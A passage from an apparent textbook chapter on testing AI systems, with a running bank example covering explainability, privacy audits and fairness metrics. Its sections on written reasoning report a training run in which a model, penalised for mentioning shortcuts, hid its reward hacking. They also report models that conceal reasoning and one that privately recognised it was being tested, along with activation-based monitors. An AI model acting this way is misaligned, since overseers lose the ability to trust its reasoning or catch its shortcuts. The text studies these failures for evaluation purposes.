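Levene and colleagues describe three levels of evaluation, taken from Doshi-Velez and Kim. The most realistic tests the system with its intended users doing their real job, such as radiologists using software that marks fractures, and compares its explanations with a human's. A cheaper version gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as choosing the best of several explanations. The cheapest uses no people and relies on a proxy for explanation quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, preferably one supported by earlier studies with people.

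Measuring what people do with explanations is better than asking them to choose the best one, because they may choose one that is fluent but false. The bank could give loan officers 200 past applications, including 40 on which the model was wrong, and show the explanations to half of the officers. If officers without explanations catch 16 of the 40 errors and those with explanations catch only 8, the explanations have made the officers too trusting. A third group could see explanations taken from other applicants' files. If these officers do as well as those with the real explanations, any benefit doesn't come from the content of the explanations.

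The result applies only to people like those in the study. Levene and colleagues point out that an explanation of a diagnosis may be clear to a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is in plain English and can influence the answer, but it may be an incomplete or false account of how the model reached it, because a model can also work things out internally without writing them down and can write down steps it doesn't use. When the bank's chatbot explains a loan decision, it is explaining a decision that a different model made. Its reasoning is evidence about the chatbot, so the bank should check its statements against the lending model, as with any counterfactual.

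When an agent makes the decision itself, a tester can adapt the deletion test by changing or removing a step of the written reasoning and checking whether the final answer changes. The tester can also add information that should not affect the decision, such as a note that the branch manager likes the applicant. If the note changes the decision in 50 of 200 cases and the reasoning mentions it in only 30 of those, the reasoning omits a known cause in 20 of the 50 cases, or 40%.

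Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

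If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, then the number mentioned in the written reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the model was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The exact figures come from one small run and may not carry over to other models. Still, as part of a suite, testers should ask developers whether they ever rewarded or penalised written reasoning, since an outsider can't tell from the text.

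Cheng also reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

### Turning internal activity into text

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

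One alternative is to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into text. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns activations into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction will be poor. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, for example, the descriptions mentioned the rhyme "rabbit" before the model wrote it. In an audit before that model's release, the method also found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

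Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because training never directly rewards truth. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, says that Anthropic itself found most of the claims in the descriptions implausible. An investigator can treat a description as a lead and check it by other means, but a rejected applicant can't, so a rejection letter shouldn't rely on this method.

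Lindsey's view in December 2026 was similar. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools also need white-box access, so the bank couldn't use them on a chatbot it rents. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from that goal to more practical problems by December 2025.

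### Whether explainability can have a pass mark

Levene and colleagues write that researchers do not clearly agree on how to measure explainability, and that the person receiving an explanation remains the main judge of it. This is a strong argument against a general pass mark. A rule such as "95% fidelity with at most 20 endings" might suit a regulator who wants an overview, but it would give little help to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

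It is a weaker argument against testing. Accuracy has no universal pass mark either, and the bank still sets one for each use. It can do the same here by naming the user and the task first:

| User | Task | Test | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Learn what would change the decision | Make the stated change and rerun the model | Approval in at least 99% of cases |
| Loan officer | Notice when the model is wrong | Compare officers with and without explanations | More errors caught with explanations |
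| Regulator | Understand the model's general policy | Measure a surrogate's fidelity on approvals and rejections separately | At least 95% on both, in a form the regulator can read |
| Developer | Find faults | Plant known faults in test models | The method names at least 19 of 20 |

The pass marks are a matter of judgement, but some failures count against an explanation for every user. If the letter says that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval, and the model still rejects the altered application, the letter is false. Tests of whether explanations are true therefore belong in the compulsory core for each type of model, while each bank adds its own tests of whether they are useful. The core tests are mostly automatic and should run after every retraining. Studies with people cost more, and the bank needs to repeat them mainly when the form of the explanation, its readers or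 their task changes. More detailed explanations can also reveal private data, so the most informative explanation that passes may not be the best one to release.

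## Privacy: what a model gives away

A bank customer could have three separate complaints about her data. The bank may have had no right to train a model on it, the trained model may reveal it, or the bank's chatbot may look up her file and disclose its contents to someone else. Each can happen without the others. For example, the bank might train a model on payment records it had promised to use only for running accounts, and the model might never reveal them.

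Testing the model can't show whether the bank had the right to use the data. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, note that in policy documents privacy means control over the use of data, while computing researchers usually treat it as part of security. Control depends on permissions, contracts and law, so the bank needs records of where each dataset came from and what customers agreed to. A suite can automate part of this check, for example by searching the training files for customers who have withdrawn permission.

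Tests can show that a model reveals its training data, but a model that passes them may still reveal some. Leaks of the data a system handles in use are easier to test for, because the tester can fill a copy of the system with made-up customer records and see where those details appear.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful in itself. If the bank trained a model only on borrowers who had missed payments, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the training data would know the neighbour had missed payments. Membership is also the least an attacker could learn about a record. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that if nobody can tell whether a record was in the training data, nobody can extract the whole record either.

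In the usual test, the attacker receives a record that is equally likely to come from the training data or from new data of the same kind, and has to guess which. The simplest attack guesses that the record is a member of the training data when the model does very well on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time. But on the 1% of images that the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. The attack was good only at recognising non-members, because models also do well on easy images they have never seen.

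An attack's average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both average 50.05% accuracy. In a database of a million people, the first attack exposes 1,000, while the second is practically useless.

They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members), such as 0.1%. At that rate, the simple attack found no members.

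The LiRA attack accounts for some records being easier for models than others. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, some with the record in question and some without it. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the confidence of the models trained on the record and another to the confidence of the rest, and checks which curve better matches the real model's confidence on that record. If a record is easy for every model, the two curves are nearly the same, so the attack doesn't mistake it for a member of the training data. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

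Later work suggests that good training removes much of this risk. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, ran LiRA with 256 shadow models on a standard set of small photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 10.3% of the training photographs. This fell to 2.7% when they used stronger methods to prevent overfitting. When they also started from a different model, pretrained on other images, it fell to 0.5%, while accuracy on new photographs rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

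They also found a warning sign that a suite can easily calculate without running any attack. It is the model's average loss (a measure of error that penalises misplaced confidence) on new data divided by its average loss on training data. This ratio fell from 71 to 1.4 across the same three set-ups, although accuracy on new data was never more than about six points below accuracy on training data.

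How much an attacker learns also depends on how many of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and is run on 10,000 people. If 1,000 of them are members, it will flag about 50 members and 9 non-members. If only 100 are members, it will flag about 5 members and 10 non-members, so most of the people it flags will have no connection to the bank. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the records LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates varied a lot from one run to the next, so the bank shouldn't use a single run to decide which customers need extra protection.

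### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation, such as training a model. The training program usually achieves it by capping each record's influence on the model and adding random noise. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* and *D*′ two datasets that differ by one person's record, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

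P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance, such as 1 in 100,000.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "member". The chance of getting one of these models is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if the person's record was in the data, and its false-positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. Therefore

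TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members when ε is 1. The limit rises to 15% when ε is 5, and there is almost no limit when ε is 10.

This limit applies to every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented yet, but it covers only what the model learns from a person's own record. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) explains that people can still draw conclusions about someone from data about others. If the lending model learns that taxi drivers often miss payments, it will lower a taxi driver's score even if that driver's record was never in the data.

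### Auditing the guarantee

A tester can use the same limit in reverse to check a developer's claim. Rearranging it gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If δ is 0 and an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln 50 (about 3.9), so a developer who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong.

That figure ignores sampling error. Suppose the tester trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it, and the attack outputs "member" for 50 of the first group and one of the second. The observed rates are 5% and 0.1%, but one false positive is very little evidence about the true rate, so the tester can be 95% confident only that ε is at least 1.9. With 100,000 models in each group and the same observed rates, this lower bound would be about 3.7.

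Tramèr and colleagues did an audit on that scale, testing a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 on a set of handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the original images and another 100,000 with one mislabelled image added. Their attack correctly detected the extra image in 4,922 models and wrongly reported it in 174 of the others, so ε was almost certainly above 2.79. A programming error had made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the number of images the program handled at a time. Training about 1,000 models would have been enough to disprove the claim.

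If the attack had failed, the claim could still have been false, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible record and every attack. A weak audit can easily miss a real violation. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), one method found no violation of a claimed ε of 1.27 even when the true value was 2.17, while a more sensitive method detected a violation when the true value was 1.57. A white-box audit, which has full access, can come much closer to the true value. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) describes a program for producing artificial data that had a true ε about twice the claimed value. A white-box audit estimated 2.03 when the claim was 1.0, and 3.92 when it was 2.0.

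Audits also take a lot of computation, often hundreds or thousands of training runs, according to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025). *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) presents a method that needs only one. The tester includes or leaves out many test records at random, trains the model, and guesses which records were included. In one experiment, 1,439 of 1,510 guesses were correct, which implied that ε was at least about 2.7.

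Checking the code can take even fewer resources. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on two datasets that differ by one record, using the same random numbers. In the second run, they replay the noisy results from the first. Any part of the program that should receive only noisy results must then behave identically. If it doesn't, raw data has reached it. They also check whether a record's actual influence exceeds the maximum assumed in the code. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, so the bank shouldn't trust a guarantee just because its software comes from a well-known library.

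### NIST's advice on privacy claims

A supplier might tell the bank that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in the data. NIST gives this as an example of the claims that its guidelines, which it finalised in March 2025, should help buyers to assess. The 2023 draft by Near and Darais describes a guarantee as a pyramid, in which each layer depends on the ones below it. For the bank, it leads to these questions:

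- **How large is ε?** The draft says that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real uses have had values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that those near the top don't always give meaningful privacy.
- **What does the guarantee protect?** If an ε of 0.1 applies to each payment, a customer with 200 payments may have an ε of 20 for her whole history.
- **How often will the bank use the data?** The values add up, so retraining on the same customers every month with an ε of 1 could bring the total to 12 in a year. More careful accounting can give a lower total.
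- **Is the software correct?** The draft compares writing it to writing cryptography, and recommends existing libraries where possible.
- **Who can see the original data?** If someone steals the raw files, the guarantee is worthless.

No single ε suits every use, because a smaller ε requires more noise, which generally lowers accuracy. A suite should report ε, δ and the unit they protect, and should not accept the label "differentially private" alone.

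### What language models remember

Membership inference is harder to test on language models, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Many researchers have used documents from before a model's training cut-off as members and later documents as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that this makes the test much too easy, because an attack can recognise a 2024 article from the events it mentions without querying the model. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets assembled after a model's release and found strong differences between members and non-members in all of them.

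*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without a proper sample of non-members, nobody can know the false-positive rate of any attack, including better ones invented later. This is a strong objection to an outsider's claim that an attack proves a company used certain documents. It doesn't apply to a developer who leaves randomly chosen records out of training.

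In properly controlled tests, early membership inference attacks on language models often did little better than chance. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that models may see each text only once among a huge number of others, so it leaves little trace, and that new texts may overlap so much with old ones that the two are hard to tell apart. Another possibility was that the attacks were too weak, since training shadow copies of a large model is so expensive.

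Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models and running LiRA on them. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained with the usual single pass through the data. In one comparison, making two passes through half the data instead raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. AUC is an average, so it has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues identified. The largest model had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the exact figures may not carry over.

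A model can also leak by reproducing its training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered two entire copyrighted novels, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is an old model, but *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes similar memorisation in Meta's Llama models. Popular books probably appear many times in training data, so these results don't show that a model would reproduce a customer's letter that appeared there only once.

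Membership inference (working out whether a text was in the training data) and extraction (getting the model to reproduce the text) need separate tests. Hayes and colleagues used a membership inference attack to rank texts by how likely they were to be in the training data, and 713 of the top 1,000 were. But they couldn't extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

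Extraction tests should also count near-copies, because a chatbot's output can reveal a customer's debts even if it misspells her street. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five small edits was 86%.

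If the bank trains its chatbot on old conversations, it can test for memorisation by adding invented customers to the training data. It could add 100, each with a random eight-digit account number, and include some once and others ten or a hundred times. After training, the tester gives the chatbot each name and asks for the account number. The chance of guessing a number is one in 100 million, so a single correct answer is strong evidence of memorisation. Getting no correct answers doesn't rule out memorisation, because a different question might still produce one.

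### Leaks from chatbots and agents

A chatbot can leak data that was never in its training set. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt before answering. If a bank's chatbot retrieves another customer's letter this way, it may quote the letter, even if the letter was removed from the training data.

The tester should check the search separately from the chatbot. In a copy of the system with 100 invented customers, a program can log in as each customer and try to retrieve every other customer's file, 9,900 combinations in all. Any file the search returns is a failure, even if the chatbot doesn't mention it, because a differently worded question might make the chatbot reveal it. If the search never returns another customer's file, the chatbot can't leak one by this route.

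To test the chatbot's answers, the tester can put a unique code in each customer's file and search for it in other customers' conversations. This misses paraphrases, such as "someone at your address is behind on a loan". A metamorphic test can catch those. The tester logs in as Anna, asks a set of questions many times, changes only Ben's balance, and asks them again. If Anna's answers change by more than they usually vary between runs, information about Ben is leaking to her, unless the two have a legitimate connection, such as a joint account.

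Agents can leak private data in places the user never sees. An agent might paste a customer's income into a web search, attach the wrong statement to an email, or save private details in a note that it later reads while helping someone else. The tester has to search for the codes in every tool call, outgoing message and stored note, as well as in the replies. The tests should include ordinary requests as well as prompt injection, because an agent can send data to the wrong place without being attacked.

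Differential privacy is little help when a customer asks a bank's model for her own balance, because the answer has to depend on her record. It is more useful when the prompt includes other people's records as examples. Researchers have begun to audit the privacy guarantees for that use, as in *SnapAudit* (2025). The bank has to protect individual files by controlling who can open them.

### The access each test needs

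| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Right to use the data | Training files, and records of their sources and customers' permissions |
| Membership inference | Queries that return the model's confidence, known members and non-members, and similar data for shadow models |
| Memorisation of planted records | Control over some of the training data, then ordinary queries |
| Audit of ε | The ability to run the training program, often hundreds of times |
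| Check of differential-privacy software | The source code |
| Leaks through documents and tools | A copy of the system with invented customers, and logs of searches and tool calls |

Jebreel and Sánchez note that membership inference attacks are nearly as effective without access to the model's internals (black-box) as with it (white-box). The list of training records matters more, because without it the tester can't work out how often the attack is right. For the bank's rented chatbot, only the AI company has that list, so the bank should ask the company for privacy test results and the methods behind them. The bank can test its own documents and tools without the company's help.

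## Fairness: which differences between groups count as a failure

A fairness test compares how a model treats different groups of people. The comparison can use several measures, and a model that treats two groups equally on one measure will usually treat them unequally on another.

Suppose the bank tests a model for high-risk loans on 2,000 past loans. It made these loans when it was lending to everyone who asked, so it knows what happened to the people the model would have rejected. Half of the borrowers came from ethnic group A and half from group B.

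| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulted | 500 | 200 |
| Rejected by the model | 500 | 200 |
| Rejected, and defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Rejected, but repaid | 100 | 40 |

### Four definitions

**Equal selection rates** means the model approves the same share of each group. This model approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, so it fails. The moral idea is that groups should share opportunities equally, whatever the reasons for their differences. The nearest legal idea is disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. The US Supreme Court accepted it in 1971 in a case against Duke Power, which required a school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither.

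**Equal error rates** means that people with the same true outcome face the same chance of a mistake. The rationale is that equally reliable borrowers deserve an equal chance of a loan. The model rejects 80% of defaulters in both groups. But it also rejects 100 of the 500 people in group A who repaid (20%), and only 40 of the 800 in group B (5%), so it fails this test too.

**Equal precision** means that a rejection is equally likely to be right in each group. The model passes, because 80% of the people it rejected in each group defaulted. The idea is that the bank should need equally strong evidence to turn anyone down. Since the lending model also produces probabilities, the tester should check calibration within each group. For example, about 90% of the people given a 90% chance of repayment should repay, whichever group they belong to.

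**Counterfactual fairness** means that an individual applicant would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. This is closest to the legal idea of disparate treatment, which Levene and colleagues illustrate with a man and a woman who have the same salary and address and are alike in everything but sex. If only the man gets the loan, the model has treated them differently because of sex.

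A tester can check for that by changing the sex on an application and running the model again. The test is easy to pass, since a model that never sees the applicant's sex can't respond to it directly. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a stricter standard that requires the tester to also change whatever the applicant's sex has caused. If a woman has spent only two years in her current job because she left the last one to have a child, the tester must estimate how long a man in her position would have stayed. That takes a causal model of people's careers, which experts could reasonably disagree about. A suite should run the simple swap but call it a swap test, because a pass doesn't establish counterfactual fairness.

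### Why the definitions conflict

The model's error rates differ because more people in group A default. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the exact relationship in 2017:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Here *p* is the base rate (the share of the group that defaults), PPV is precision, TPR is the share of defaulters whom the model rejects, and FPR is the share of good payers whom it rejects. The formula follows from counting rejections. The model correctly rejects a share *p* × TPR of the group. For each correct rejection, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is 0.25 when precision is 0.8. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is wrongly rejected, and dividing that by the share that repays, 1 − *p*, gives the FPR.

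If a model has a precision and TPR of 0.8 in two groups, its FPR is 0.20 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.05 in a group with a base rate of 0.2. Retraining cannot make the two FPRs equal while precision and TPR stay at 0.8 in both groups.

Equal selection rates would cause a different problem. To approve 65% of each group, the bank would have to reject 350 people in each. Only 200 people in group B defaulted, so at least 150 of the people rejected from that group would have repaid. In group A, at least 150 people who went on to default would get loans, which would harm them as well as the bank.

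There are exceptions. A model can meet all three group criteria at once if both groups have the same base rate. If the base rates differ, a model that never rejects a good payer can still have equal precision and equal error rates in both groups, but it will approve a different share of each group.

The conflict is also smaller when the groups' base rates are close. If the base rates were 22% and 20%, the FPRs would be 5.6% and 5.0%, and a suite could reasonably treat them as equal. Better predictions also reduce the conflict. Raising precision from 80% to 95% in the original example would cut the FPRs to 4.2% and 1.1%, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to about 3. The bank should therefore look for better data before deciding which group will bear the errors.

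Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination, because they can arise even when the bank's probabilities are accurate and it applies one cut-off to everyone. That is a good reason not to treat an unequal FPR as proof of bias, but good payers in group A are still four times as likely to be turned down as good payers in group B. The bank could equalise the FPRs by setting a different cut-off for each group, but it would then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their ethnicity, which is often illegal.

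A suite therefore can't require every criterion at once. It should report all the group figures and apply a pass mark only to the criteria that somebody has chosen for that use.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark for fairness is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the loan example, the ratio is 50%/80%, or 0.63, so the model fails.

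The rule is easy to calculate and needs no information about who would have repaid, but it has serious limits:

- **Sample size.** If a bank approves five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, although two more approvals would have made the groups equal. If it approves 50,000 of 100,000 men and 41,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, although luck can't explain the difference. The guidelines allow for both situations, but people who quote the rule often leave that out.
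- **Choice of outcome.** Approving 98% of men and 90% of women gives a ratio of 0.92. The same bank rejects women five times as often as men.
- **Several stages.** A hiring process with three stages could have a ratio of 0.85 at each and pass every time, while the ratio for the whole process is 0.61.
- **Justification.** The ratio is the same whether the model uses income or star signs.

In American employment law, a low ratio is only the start of a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out three steps. The complainant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity, the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the complainant can then point to an equally effective alternative with less impact.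 A suite can produce evidence for each step by measuring selection rates, measuring the model's accuracy, and searching for equally accurate models with a smaller gap. The search is the most useful to a developer because it may find a fairer model to use instead.

The same opinion argues that the 1978 guidelines' use of disparities will lead employers who fear liability for unequal results to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court found that doing so was discrimination. The opinion concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should count only where it suggests intentional discrimination. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older approach and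 argues that an AI screening tool should have to measure what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws.

The New Haven case is a good argument against forcing selection rates to be equal, but a weaker one against measuring them. An employer that finds a large gap can check whether its test predicts good work, and even on the Justice Department's reading, a gap can be evidence of intent to discriminate. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims also continue. The four-fifths rule may still lose its official status. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring.

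Lending rules have changed more. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that since 21 July 2026 the main federal rule on credit discrimination has expressly excluded disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the regulator's reading. British law still prohibits indirect discrimination, its version of disparate impact, unless the lender can justify the practice. The same model with the same figures could therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, so a suite should keep its measurements separate from any legal pass mark.

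### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City requires fairness tests for automated hiring and promotion tools under Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark, so this law allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

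*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these tests "disparate impact" audits instead of bias audits because they measure only disparate impact, and only for race and gender. A tool could reject every applicant over 50 or every wheelchair user without affecting the ratios.

For the same study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or is used to overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets any of these conditions, and outsiders can't easily check. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have produced such small differences between groups, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law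 didn't apply to them.

In the latest official review, published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as data quality and the auditor's independence. This comparison leaves out employers that published nothing.

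The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence when most complaints might never have reached it. It accepted ten of the review's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Enforcement may still become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff, a new analytics division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

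This suggests that when a bank or regulator designs its own rules, the organisation under test shouldn't decide whether the test applies to it, and somebody has to check for missing reports as well as read the published ones.

### Missing data, small groups and biased labels

To compare groups, the tester has to know who belongs to them. Many lenders don't know this about their customers, and outside mortgage lending, US rules have long stopped most lenders from asking about race or sex. Employers may soon keep fewer records too. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a vote to propose ending the reports employers file on the make-up of their workforce. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, dates the vote to 21 July 2026 and opposes the change.

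The tester can ask applicants to volunteer their ethnicity, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. The tester can also guess ethnicity from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses tend to hide disparities. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of one group and 60% of another, a ratio of 0.75. If the groups are the same size and the tester assigns 20% of each to the other, the measured rates will be 76% and 64%. The ratio rises to 0.84, and the model passes the four-fifths rule because of the wrong guesses. The tester should check the guesses against a sample of people whose ethnicity is known and correct the result.

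Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss a problem. Suppose the bank approves 80 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men and 80 of 100 Black women. The approval rate is 70% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so separate tests of sex and race find no difference, even though the bank approves white women and Black men much less often than the other two groups.

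The remedy is to test combinations, but the groups soon become tiny. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 combinations, and some may contain so few of the bank's applicants that the confidence intervals are too wide to support any verdict. New York requires auditors to test combinations of sex and ethnicity but lets them leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Among 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 199 people. Auditors would do better to report the result for such a group as "inconclusive" and collect more cases, or combine several years of data.

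Biased labels are harder to detect because the tester measures errors against those labels. Suppose bank staff used to telephone late payers in rich areas and give them another month, but recorded late payers elsewhere as defaulters. A model that reproduced these records perfectly would show no errors in either group, but it would still be unfair to people in poorer areas.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm widely used in American health care that chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test of how well the algorithm predicted costs would not have found the problem.

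Selection rates don't depend on these labels, which is the best reason to always report them. If selection rates differ widely between groups, the tester should find out who recorded the outcomes and how, even if the error rates are equal.

### Speech and images

For a speech model, the natural comparison is word error rate by accent or dialect. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large technology companies on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still works.

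The bank should test with two kinds of recording: people with different accents reading the same sentences, and real calls. When the sentences are the same, any gap in accuracy between groups must come from their voices or the recordings. Real calls also differ in vocabulary and background noise, so they better reflect what customers will experience. IBM's AITEST includes accent tests. The bank should also compare how often the system gets amounts and words like "not" wrong for each group, since a group could have a typical word error rate and still have its payments misheard more often.

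Image models need similar comparisons. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades*, from 2018, tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. If the bank compares customers' faces with their passports, it should measure how often it wrongly turns away members of each group. The payslip reader could also be unfair, even though it doesn't process faces. If it does badly on handwritten payslips, and farm workers are more likely to have them, it will delay their loans.

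### Bias tests for language models

Tests of bias in language models come in two main kinds. A stereotype benchmark checks what a model associates with different groups. In BBQ, a well-known example, some questions don't give enough information to answer. One might describe a man and a woman, then ask which of them was bad at mathematics. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the woman shows a stereotype. A decision test gives the model a realistic task, changes only the person's apparent group and checks whether the decision changes.

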